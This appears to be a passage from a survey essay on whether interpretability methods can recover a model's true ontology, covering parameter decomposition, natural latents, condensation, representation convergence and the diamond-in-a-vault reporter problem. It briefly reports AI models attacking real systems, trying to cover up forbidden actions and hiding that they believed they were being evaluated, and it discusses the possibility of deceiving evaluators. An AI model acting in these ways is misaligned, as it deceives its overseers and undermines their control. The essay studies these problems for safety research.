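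Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible removal. In a network with superposition, unused circuits each add a little noise that normally averages out, and an unlimited search could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative. They haven't settled how strict the test should be, so the analyst has to choose this too.

### How much non-uniqueness remains

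Parameter decomposition removes some of the freedom that affects SAEs. If a reparametrisation changes the coordinates of the residual stream, the parts change with them, but their ranks and the effect of removing them stay the same, whereas an SAE's loss can change. Patterns in the data that the model ignores also have less influence on the decomposition, because a part counts as important only if removing it changes the output.

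Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey note that the three demands can conflict, so the analyst still has to choose how to weight them. In VPD, the penalty on importance is among the most sensitive settings. Reconstructions are poor if it is too high, and too many parts stay active if it is too low.

Description length itself returns when VPD groups rank-one parts into larger components. Each time the network needs a component, the grouping method charges

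log₂ k + αr

bits, where k is the number of components and r is the component's rank. The first term is the cost of naming the component to someone who already has the full list. The second is the cost of sending the component itself to someone who doesn't, and α sets the balance between the two.

Suppose there are 10,000 components, and two of them have rank one and are needed equally often. With α at about 6.6, the method merges the two if the network needs the second in more than half of the cases where it needs the first. With α at about 60, it merges them only if the network needs the second in more than 90% of those cases. So α determines how often two parts must be needed together to count as one mechanism, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully. They also acknowledge that a short description of the weights used for an input is only a proxy for a short description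 of the computation, which also includes the nonlinearities. They know of no principled general measure of how simple a part is.

Repeated training gives the most direct evidence on uniqueness. The researchers ran VPD with five seeds and matched each part to the most similar part in another run. The average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that parts read and 0.48 for the directions they write, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output were more consistent, scoring 0.81 for the type that works on one layer at a time. But transcoders trained only on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. Part of VPD's instability may therefore come from this training goal, which constrains what happens inside the network less.

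Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to the network. This can happen in simple cases. If the layer that copies two numbers receives points spread evenly around a circle, every pair of perpendicular directions meets the three demands equally well. Treating the whole plane as one component of rank two would remove the ambiguity. In the language model, however, grouping only raised the average similarity between runs from 0.28 for whole rank-one parts to 0.32 for the grouped components.

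## Whether different learners must arrive at the same concepts

Parameter decomposition, like sparse autoencoders, gives different parts on different runs. But two sets of parts can carry the same information, and according to several theories, any good learner must acquire some of this information from the data. These theories are based on the world a network models rather than on its weights or activations. If the theories are right, different networks should end up with some of the same concepts, however they learn them.

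### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Two learners can make the same predictions with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner's latent variable must be a function of the other's. They divide the data into parts X₁ and X₂, and call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

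- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and we flip the coin in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has 700 heads, we expect about 700 in the second. But if we already know the bias, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because we can usually estimate it from either batch alone to within about three percentage points.

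Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem states that if Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. By redundancy, we can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results are always equal. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two results are too. Two quantities can be both equal and independent only if they don't vary, so once we know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible. If both latent variables are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled.

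Mediation alone does not guarantee that one learner's latent variable is a function of another's. Another learner could use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent variable that is a function of every possible alternative must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### When natural latents are approximate or missing

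The theorem also has an approximate form, with errors measured in bits. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still share once we know Λ. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when we know only one part, taking whichever part leaves more. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. For example, let Λ be the coin's bias and Λ′ be whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. Then ε_med is zero and ε_red is 0.058 bits, so once we know the bias, at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about which side was more common. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

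The more common side is not a natural latent, though, because it carries at most 1 bit of the nearly 4 bits that the batches share. The exact bias isn't one either, because no finite batch reveals it exactly. As a compromise, we can record which of ten equal ranges contains the bias. By a rough calculation, one batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the range, and the batches still share about 1 bit once we know the range. Even in this simple case, another learner could shift all the ranges by 0.05 and do about as well. Knowing the range in one scheme would then leave two equally likely ranges in the other.

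Many distributions have no natural latent. Suppose two fair coins land the same way 90% of the time. All four combinations of heads and tails sometimes occur, so the only quantity we can compute from either coin alone and always get the same result is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins usually agree. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that shared value.

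The two learners must also divide the data into the same parts. A coin's bias is roughly natural over two long batches of flips but not over individual flips, because a single flip gives little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in systems such as a gas at equilibrium, where the temperature can be estimated from any sizeable region and distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The theorem doesn't establish whether the concepts we use to describe text or images have these properties.

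### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the parts, but most data have structure at several levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives each latent variable a scope, the set of observations it helps to explain. *Elementary condensation*, a post that tries out the theory, gives the example of three-word sequences. One fair coin picks a topic for the whole sequence, animals or tools. Another coin then picks each word, either "cat" or "dog" for animals and either "hammer" or "saw" for tools.

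We must be able to reconstruct each word from the latent variables whose scope includes it. To score a set of latent variables, we imagine a question about a group of words. Answering it requires reading every latent variable whose scope overlaps the group, and the score is the total number of bits read, not counting information already contained in latent variables of wider scope. The score can't be lower than the information in the group of words. If it equals that minimum for every possible question, the condensation is perfect.

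If we store each word separately, answering a question about the first two words takes 4 bits, although they contain only 3, because both copies include the topic. If we store the topic once, with all three words as its scope, and add one bit for each word, answering the same question takes 3 bits. If the topic's scope covers only the second and third words, we have to store the first word whole, and answering the question takes 4 bits again.

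Two perfect condensations of the same data can use different latent variables. The variable for the first word could separate "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", or "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Neither variable determines the other on its own, but each determines the other once we know whether the topic is animals or tools. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains Eisenstat's general result that a latent variable in one perfect condensation, together with all those of wider scope, carries the same information as the corresponding variables in another. Natural latents are the special case with only one shared variable.

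A condensation is perfect only if every observation reveals all the latent variables whose scope includes it, and the latent variables are independent except through those of wider scope. These conditions are strict, but when they hold only approximately, a more general theorem limits how much information about one condensation's variables can be missing from a somewhat larger group of variables in the other.

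*Research directions in condensation* sketches, without proof, conditions under which the match is closer. They limit the size of the model, allow only small departures from independence, and require that any large enough sample of a variable's scope nearly determines that variable. If the shared variables in both condensations also have clearly different scopes, the variables match one to one. If only one condensation has clearly different scopes, each of its variables matches a group in the other. If neither does, a small set of variables in one still nearly determines each variable in the other.

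A random walk shows why we can't always expect a one-to-one match between different learners' concepts. Suppose a walker steps left or right at random each second. One analyst records the walker's position at the halfway point, then repeatedly halves each interval and records the position at each new midpoint. Another does the same but divides each interval a third of the way along. Both schemes work because, given the position at any moment, the steps before it are independent of the steps after it. But positions at different moments are different variables, and a few nearby positions from one scheme only let us estimate a position in the other.

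The theory doesn't provide a method for finding good condensations, but it can be used to score features found in other ways. *Elementary condensation* does this for GPT-2 small. On the openings of children's stories, SAE units scored better than principal components. Principal components scored better on a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated, because the test allowed four SAE units and each covered only one word. These experiments don't test the central prediction that two sets of features with good scores contain the same concepts.

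### Causal states and beliefs

For sequences, there is always a unique minimal summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. In computational mechanics, a theory of structure in sequences, this summary is called the causal state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Any summary that predicts equally well must keep apart pasts that give different probabilities, so it must determine the causal state.

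*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. If we start at an unknown point and see "01", the next digit is random and the one after it is certainly 0. If we see "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. The two pasts belong to different causal states even though the prediction for the next digit is the same.

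Causal states exist even where natural latents don't, because they only have to be computable from the past. But for the two coins that agree 90% of the time, learners who predict in opposite directions end up with different minimal summaries. The summary for predicting the second coin from the first is the first coin itself, and the summary for predicting the first from the second is the second coin.

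Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers learn structure of this kind. They generated sequences from a process with hidden states, as in the example, where the hidden state is the current position in the pattern. An observer who knows the process can hold a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and update it with Bayes' rule after every symbol. When the process has three hidden states, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, these points form a fractal.

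They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 and used linear regression to estimate the belief states from its 64-dimensional activations. The activations, projected onto a plane, formed nearly the same fractal. The match held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

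A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Many of its belief states give the same next-symbol prediction. The final layer did not preserve the differences between these states, but the layers together did. Distances between the belief states recovered from the activations closely followed the true distances (R² = 0.95), and followed differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The model therefore retained information about the future beyond the next symbol, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

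In these experiments, the researchers knew the process that generated the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Belief states also depend on how we describe that process. Splitting one hidden state into two identical copies adds a dimension to the beliefs without changing the probability of any sequence or the causal states.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on different texts share some features, but those SAEs decomposed the same model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data.

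"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether vision and language models represent the world in similar ways, using 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, a vision model was used to find the ten most similar images, and a language model was used to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The similarity score is the average share of image-caption pairs that appear in both lists. More capable language models had higher scores when compared with vision models.

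Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Some decline is natural, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are much closer matches. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. But models of the same type kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew. Vision and language models also kept agreeing when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not finer structure.

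Some of the disagreement comes from the captions, not the models. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, points out that one caption describes only part of a scene, and uses several captions of the same scene to correct for this. The correction can change which models seem closest to vision. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters matched a vision model more closely than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia models on video clips.

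Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer follow the original trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test when the captions were detailed and written by people, and 0.46 when they were the original Wikipedia captions. Agreement had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test. Even with good captions, the agreement score between vision and language models was only a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

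Vision and language models have partly similar representations, but this doesn't show that reality forces them on every learner. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so the models may agree because they learn from the same human interests. The tests also provide little evidence about features. They compare nearest neighbours, which stay the same when a model's activations are rotated, so even perfect agreement would not identify which directions are the features. A theorem by Balestriero and LeCun, which Kutlu describes, has the same limit. It shows that certain networks trained separately on different types of data learn the same representation, but only up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two independent observations of one scene.

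### Contravariance theory

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, make the stronger claim that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and the more the solutions must resemble each other. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map and a constant shift turn one network's activations into the other's. The networks are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from order and scale.

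Their first theorem shows when weak alignment implies strong alignment. Suppose two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers. Each neuron that matters to the task puts a bend in the network's response where the neuron's input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove that bend, so the other network must have a neuron that bends in the same place. If the task requires at least m such neurons in a layer of d, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must match. For example, if the task requires 600 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% must match.

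The second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. If the networks are minimal, which roughly means that no layer has redundant units, the neurons one layer earlier must match, and so must those in each earlier layer in turn. This holds for all but a vanishingly small share of weight settings. For transformers, the theory implies that MLP neurons and attention heads match, but that the residual stream matches only up to a linear map, which is consistent with its having no preferred basis.

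Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has tested whether trained networks are minimal, or whether training tends towards the rare weight settings where the theorem fails. Some evidence suggests that trained networks often don't meet the theorem's conditions. When Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers trained from different seeds, the typical neuron in one had no close match in the other. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks solved the same task almost equally well using different steps, so either they violate some condition of the theorem or the task is too easy.

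The version for approximate alignment also weakens with depth, because a mismatch can grow at each step back through the network. If it can double at every layer, a small difference at the end allows one 1,024 times as large ten layers earlier. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated how fast it can grow in real networks. Even a perfect match would be a match between neurons, which can be polysemantic.

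### A variable in the data and a variable in the network

Even if a variable is canonical for the data, a network need not use it. The theorem on natural latents guarantees that any latent variable satisfying mediation determines the natural one, but it doesn't limit how hard the natural one is to extract. A complete record of the first 1,000 coin flips satisfies mediation, and so does an encrypted copy. Both are enough to estimate the coin's bias, but neither has a separate part that represents it. Likewise, a network that predicts perfectly must distinguish causal states, but it could do so in a form that no simple feature captures.

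A network's use of a canonical variable can also differ from that variable's role in the data. In the example with three words, the topic's scope is all three, because each word reveals the topic. But a model that predicts words from left to right has no information about the topic before it reads the first word. As *Elementary condensation* points out, deleting the topic feature would make the model worse at predicting the second and third words but not the first. If we judged the topic's scope by what the model uses it for, we would leave out the first word and get the condensation that needs an extra bit.

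Networks can also behave alike without having aligned internal representations, as in two 2025 studies cited by Koepke and colleagues. Shai and colleagues' regression shows that the activations contain the belief states in linear form, but not that later layers use them. A direct test would be to move an activation from one belief state to another within the plane and check whether the model's predictions for the next several symbols change as Bayes' rule requires.

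## What it means to recover a model's true ontology

In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what exists. A model's ontology is the set of concepts or variables in which the model represents its subject matter. Interpretability researchers sometimes describe their goal as recovering this set, but they can mean at least four different things:

- The single-list view: a model has one true list of concepts, which a good enough method would find.
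- Pluralism: some ways of dividing up a model are better than others, but several may be equally good.
- The functional view: a model's concepts are the variables that its later computation reads, whether or not people have words for them.
- The tool view: features are worth having if they help people predict, monitor or repair a model, and it doesn't matter whether they are the model's own.

Chughtai and Bushnaq take the functional view, defining a model's features by its computation rather than its activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) are closer to pluralism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They treat the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis to test for each phenomenon, and allow that several levels of description may capture different parts of one mechanism. The functional view allows for one list of features or several, depending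 on how many sets of variables fit what the later layers do.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about an idealized set of features is a version of the single-list view. In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described a more demanding version, the strong feature hypothesis, and argued that it is probably false. The hypothesis assumes that a model computes only with linear directions and that each direction stands for something a person can understand on its own. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely. Smith accepts that many directions represent recognisable features, but doubts that everything in a model works this way.

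One of Smith's objections is that the supposedly simple concepts are not clearly simple. "Dog" could be a single concept or a compound of all the breeds. Another is that a model might use something like a loop counter in a computer program. A counter has a definite role but doesn't correspond to any property of the input, so reading the texts that activate it would not reveal its meaning. Smith had found a milder version of this problem in small Pythia models, where some SAE units tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical circuit, but their top-activating texts suggested something narrower.

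Smith's remaining objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations. Some part of the program records the choice, but perhaps no part represents the reason for it. Some of a system's knowledge must also consist only in behaving the right way, because if it stored all its knowledge as explicit rules, it would need more rules to apply those rules, and so on without end.

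Of these objections, only the example of dogs and breeds bears directly on whether there is one list of features. The network's structure might settle that case, for instance if it has a neuron for dogs and none for poodles. If some knowledge is tacit, a list of features cannot explain everything a model does, but the list of what it represents explicitly could still be unique. A loop counter would belong on that list under an unfamiliar name.

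### Neurons as the model's own units

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for something close to this, that a network's neurons are its legible building blocks. The essay's example is again InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but used architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

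In the language model Qwen3-32B, a preliminary audit assigned one main job to about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative responses) and two related jobs to another 7%. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons whose responses broaden during training. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

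If these results hold up, neurons could be both unique and explanatory. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides further evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, a language model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

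Even so, a list of neurons is not a list of concepts, because some neurons have several roles. Tigges and colleagues separate these roles by clustering the subcircuits that each neuron takes part in, which again requires the analyst to choose a resolution. They also note that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what we count as one concept.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. We could count this as one concept (the name) or two. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a fact may not correspond to any single item on the list.

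### What laboratories now say they are looking for

Two large laboratories have moved towards the tool view, at least in their research plans. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and six other members of Google DeepMind's team, announces a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. In a companion post, the team's researchers add that they do not need near-complete understanding to have a significant impact.

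*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in December. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. The team also has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

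These are decisions about what to work on, not claims about what models contain. A researcher can believe that a true list exists and still think it is too far off to be worth pursuing. A practical aim doesn't remove the question of what models contain, either. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a false answer to that can still be useful to an investigator.

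One method used in such investigations does not require a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so two descriptions that named different concepts would score the same if they allowed equally good reconstructions, although Anthropic presents the method to the public as turning Claude's thoughts into text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs that the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, which is better evidence than a plausible description alone.

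### Natural kinds and the ugly duckling

The single-list view resembles realism about natural kinds, which holds that some classifications follow divisions in nature. Gold is a standard example. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and this explains gold's colour, density and chemical behaviour. A chemist who sorts samples by atomic number can therefore predict many of their other properties.

Conventionalists reply that people draw the boundaries to suit their own purposes, as they did with the constellations, whose stars can look close together from Earth but be far apart. The philosopher John Dupré took a middle position, arguing that many overlapping classifications reflect real similarities. A cook who groups tomatoes with cucumbers and a botanist who groups them with deadly nightshade are both right.

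Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from the 1960s, implies that similarity cannot determine a model's true ontology unless some properties count for more than others. For example, three inputs, a poodle, a terrier and a tractor, form eight possible groups, including the empty one, and each group can define a property. The poodle and the terrier share two of these properties, because both belong to the group of those two and to the group of all three. The poodle and the tractor also share two, so by this count the poodle is as similar to the tractor as it is to the terrier. In general, any two of n objects share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

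A conventionalist would say that the analyst decides which properties count, but a realist can answer that the network determines this. Suppose the activations for the poodle, terrier and tractor lie on a line at 0, 1 and 10, and a later neuron can only test whether an activation is above or below some threshold. It can detect six of the eight properties, because no threshold separates the terrier from both of the others. The poodle and the terrier still share two of these six properties, but the poodle and the tractor now share only one.

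This breaks one tie without any help from the analyst, which counts in favour of the functional view. It does not break the other, because the terrier shares two properties with each of its neighbours. The terrier is nine times closer to the poodle, but in two or more dimensions comparisons of distance can depend on the choice of coordinates.

### The argument from plurality

The disagreements between SAE training runs and between circuits suggest an argument against claims to have found a model's ontology:

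1. If a model has a true ontology, every adequate method will find it.
2. Adequate methods disagree.
3. So no method has found a true ontology.

Taken literally, the premises imply that there is no true ontology, because adequate methods would agree if there were one. Anyone who believes in a true ontology must therefore reject at least one of the premises.

The argument's weak point is the word "adequate". If a method is adequate only when it finds the true ontology, premise 1 is true by definition, but then the disagreements show only that some methods are inadequate. If a method is adequate when it passes current tests, such as rebuilding activations from interpretable units, premise 2 is well supported but premise 1 is doubtful. Almost all of Chanin's SAEs passed one such test on artificial data, although some matched the true features much better than others.

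Someone who believes in the single list can reply that current methods are just poor estimators of it. Two faulty thermometers can disagree even when there is a true temperature. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. If poor estimation explains the disagreement, methods should agree more as they improve. The evidence so far is mixed, because longer training often increased agreement between SAEs, but more accurate reconstruction did not always do so. This reply also accepts the argument's conclusion that nobody has found the true ontology yet.

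More hopefully, the methods may find overlapping parts of the same ontology. Some SAE atoms reappear in almost every run. Cammarata's essay, as summarised in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), also reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. Agreement between SAEs and neurons is stronger evidence than agreement between two SAEs, which might match only because both were trained to produce sparse codes. But the shared part is not the whole ontology. Rare atoms tend to be the least stable, and a safety researcher may be looking for a rare concept, such as one for deceiving an evaluator.

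Perhaps the outputs only look different and can be translated into one another, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. The second temperature is warmer on both scales, but whether it is "twice as hot" depends on the scale. Hu, Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend looking for what stays the same when the components change, such as the region of activation space that several SAEs share.

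Translation can be too easy, because more than one translation can fit the same evidence. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the linguist can't tell which by watching, because the two are always present together. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before doesn't help, since the linguist can translate the word for "same" as "part of the same animal".

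Quine later generalized this point. We can replace every object a language refers to with a different one and reinterpret the predicates to match, without changing which sentences are true. Similarly, we can replace a network's activations h with Dh and the weights W that act on them with WD⁻¹, without changing the network's output. Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers can intervene on a network's internal parts, but as with Newman's objection, this narrows the choice of ontology only if something limits which translations count. If every invertible rewriting counts, a layer's neurons and any rotation of them express the same ontology, so there is little left to discover.

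Pluralists can instead reject premise 1 and say that several ontologies are true together. Dennett's 1991 article "Real Patterns" gives one way to make sense of this, by counting a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every data point. Suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between ten black and ten white, except that a random 1% have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits, while describing the exceptions takes about 80 bits, plus a few more for the rule.

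Two observers might find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Both could make money by betting on what comes next, and Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact about which pattern is the real one. Not every pattern is real, however, because many don't let us describe the data in fewer bits. Contradictory claims also can't both be true. An activation can contain both the pattern "blue" plus "square" and the pattern "blue square", but a network that sums x, y and z on a single input can't have started both by adding x to y and by adding y to z.

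The argument from plurality is therefore a good reason not to treat any one current method's output as the model's ontology. But it doesn't show that a model has no ontology, because it relies on premise 1, which assumes that adequate methods would reveal a single ontology. Pluralists and critics of current tests both have reason to reject that assumption.

### Claims that do and don't need a unique decomposition

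Many claims about models do not depend on having the one true list of features. One example is the claim that some information can be read linearly at layer 12. This claim does not refer to a dictionary of features, so its truth does not depend on which dictionary we choose. It also stays true if we multiply the activation h by an invertible matrix D. If a weighted sum with weights w gives the right answer from h, the weights wD⁻¹ give the same answer from Dh. For example, the weights (1, 0) give 4 from the activation (4, 5). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns this activation into (9, 5), and the weights (1, −1) again give 4.

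The claim that moving h along a direction changes the model's answer is equally safe. Adding a vector v to h changes the next layer's input by Wv. If a reparametrisation replaces h with Dh, adding Dv has the same effect. Because the claim is only about the effect of adding v, it stays true even if other directions have the same effect.

Combining the two claims takes more care, because weights for reading and vectors for adding transform differently. Suppose the direction (1, 0) both reads a concept and, when added, changes the model's answer. In the new coordinates, the reading weights become (1, −1) while the added vector stays (1, 0), so they are 45 degrees apart. The claim that the concept has a single direction for both purposes therefore depends partly on the coordinates. Rotations preserve it, so it is safer in a residual stream that permits only rotations.

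Neither claim shows what role the information plays. Hu, Jiang and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region, so the immediate disruption was partly an effect on other regions. Language models can similarly compensate for an ablated attention head. To identify a component's role, researchers have to predict which later quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same.

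On the functional view, claiming that a variable is one of the model's own concepts requires evidence that later computation reads it. The variable should also keep its role on new inputs. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour, which suggests that connections can help identify such variables. The variable must also explain the later computation better than the alternatives do. If "red" and "square" explain it as well as "red square" does, we can say that the model represents the colour, but not that "red square" is its own unit.

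Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, make this stronger kind of claim about the J-lens, which they describe as reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. The lens averages Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how small changes at one point affect another, over many positions in text. In their tests of reasoning, an improved version more reliably found the intermediate variables that the model used, which supports the claim for those variables. But the lens outputs tokens, so a concept that no single token expresses would show up only indirectly, if at all.

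The most demanding claim is that a list of features is complete and contains nothing harmful, so the model represents nothing harmful. Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility of checking a model's safety by enumerating its features. This would require a dictionary that leaves no feature out, and accurate reconstruction of the model's activations is weak evidence of that. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and its contribution on that token has the same squared length as a typical activation. The feature adds about a millionth of the activations' total squared length, so a dictionary could miss it entirely and still account for 99.9999% of that total.

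The descriptions would also have to be right on rare and hostile inputs, not just on typical text. Checking each feature separately would not be enough, because harmless features can form a harmful combination, and a dictionary of 10,000 atoms has about 50 million pairs alone. Finally, the model would have to represent everything relevant explicitly. Smith points out that a bacterium behaves much as if it were trying to maximise its reproductive success, although nothing inside it represents that goal. A model could similarly act as if it had a harmful aim without representing that aim, and even a unique and complete list of its features would then omit it.

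### Finding one thing that matters

Ontology identification is the problem of finding where a model represents something that people care about. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed a well-known version in 2021. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people can see the diamond only through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. If the AI's internal state distinguishes this theft from a safe diamond, people would like a reporter, a readout of that state that truthfully answers whether the diamond is still there.

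This doesn't require a unique decomposition, because a reporter is a function of the activations and several dictionaries could lead to the same one. The harder problem is choosing between reporters. One might track whether the diamond is there, and another whether a person watching the camera would believe it is. If people label 1,000 examples correctly, both reporters can match every label, and a million more examples of the same kind wouldn't separate them. That takes different evidence, such as staged thefts that fool the camera, or interventions that change one quantity without the other. Natural latents would help if people and the model shared them, because the model's state would then have to contain the quantity people mean, though not necessarily in an accessible form.

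The model may also have no variable that matches our concept, only several that are related to it. How to combine them then depends on what we care about. Suppose an operation turned a dog's whole body into its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use the molecules in ordinary food. A diamond, however, would be as good as the original after the same change. The geometry of the change does not explain why it matters for the dog but not for the diamond. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules also could not have included the case in the training examples.

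There is an argument that no method can extend our concepts to such cases automatically and safely. Suppose a method always produced a reporter that was never wrong when it answered yes, and that correctly settled at least one case beyond its labelled examples. We could add that case to the examples and run the method again. Repeating this would seem to settle every case from a few easy ones. That is hard to believe, because some cases depend on values that the easy ones don't involve.

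But this does not prove impossibility. Each round might add only a trivial case, such as a text with an extra space at the end, and never reach the difficult ones. Small errors would also add up. If each round had an independent 99% chance of being right, all 100 rounds would be right only about 37% of the time.

A reporter can still be useful if it answers "unclear" when our concept gives no definite answer. A system that chooses plans could then keep to those where the answer is clearly yes. This works only if the reporter can identify the unclear cases. An ordinary health check wouldn't reveal that the mirror-image dog is one, because the dog would pass.
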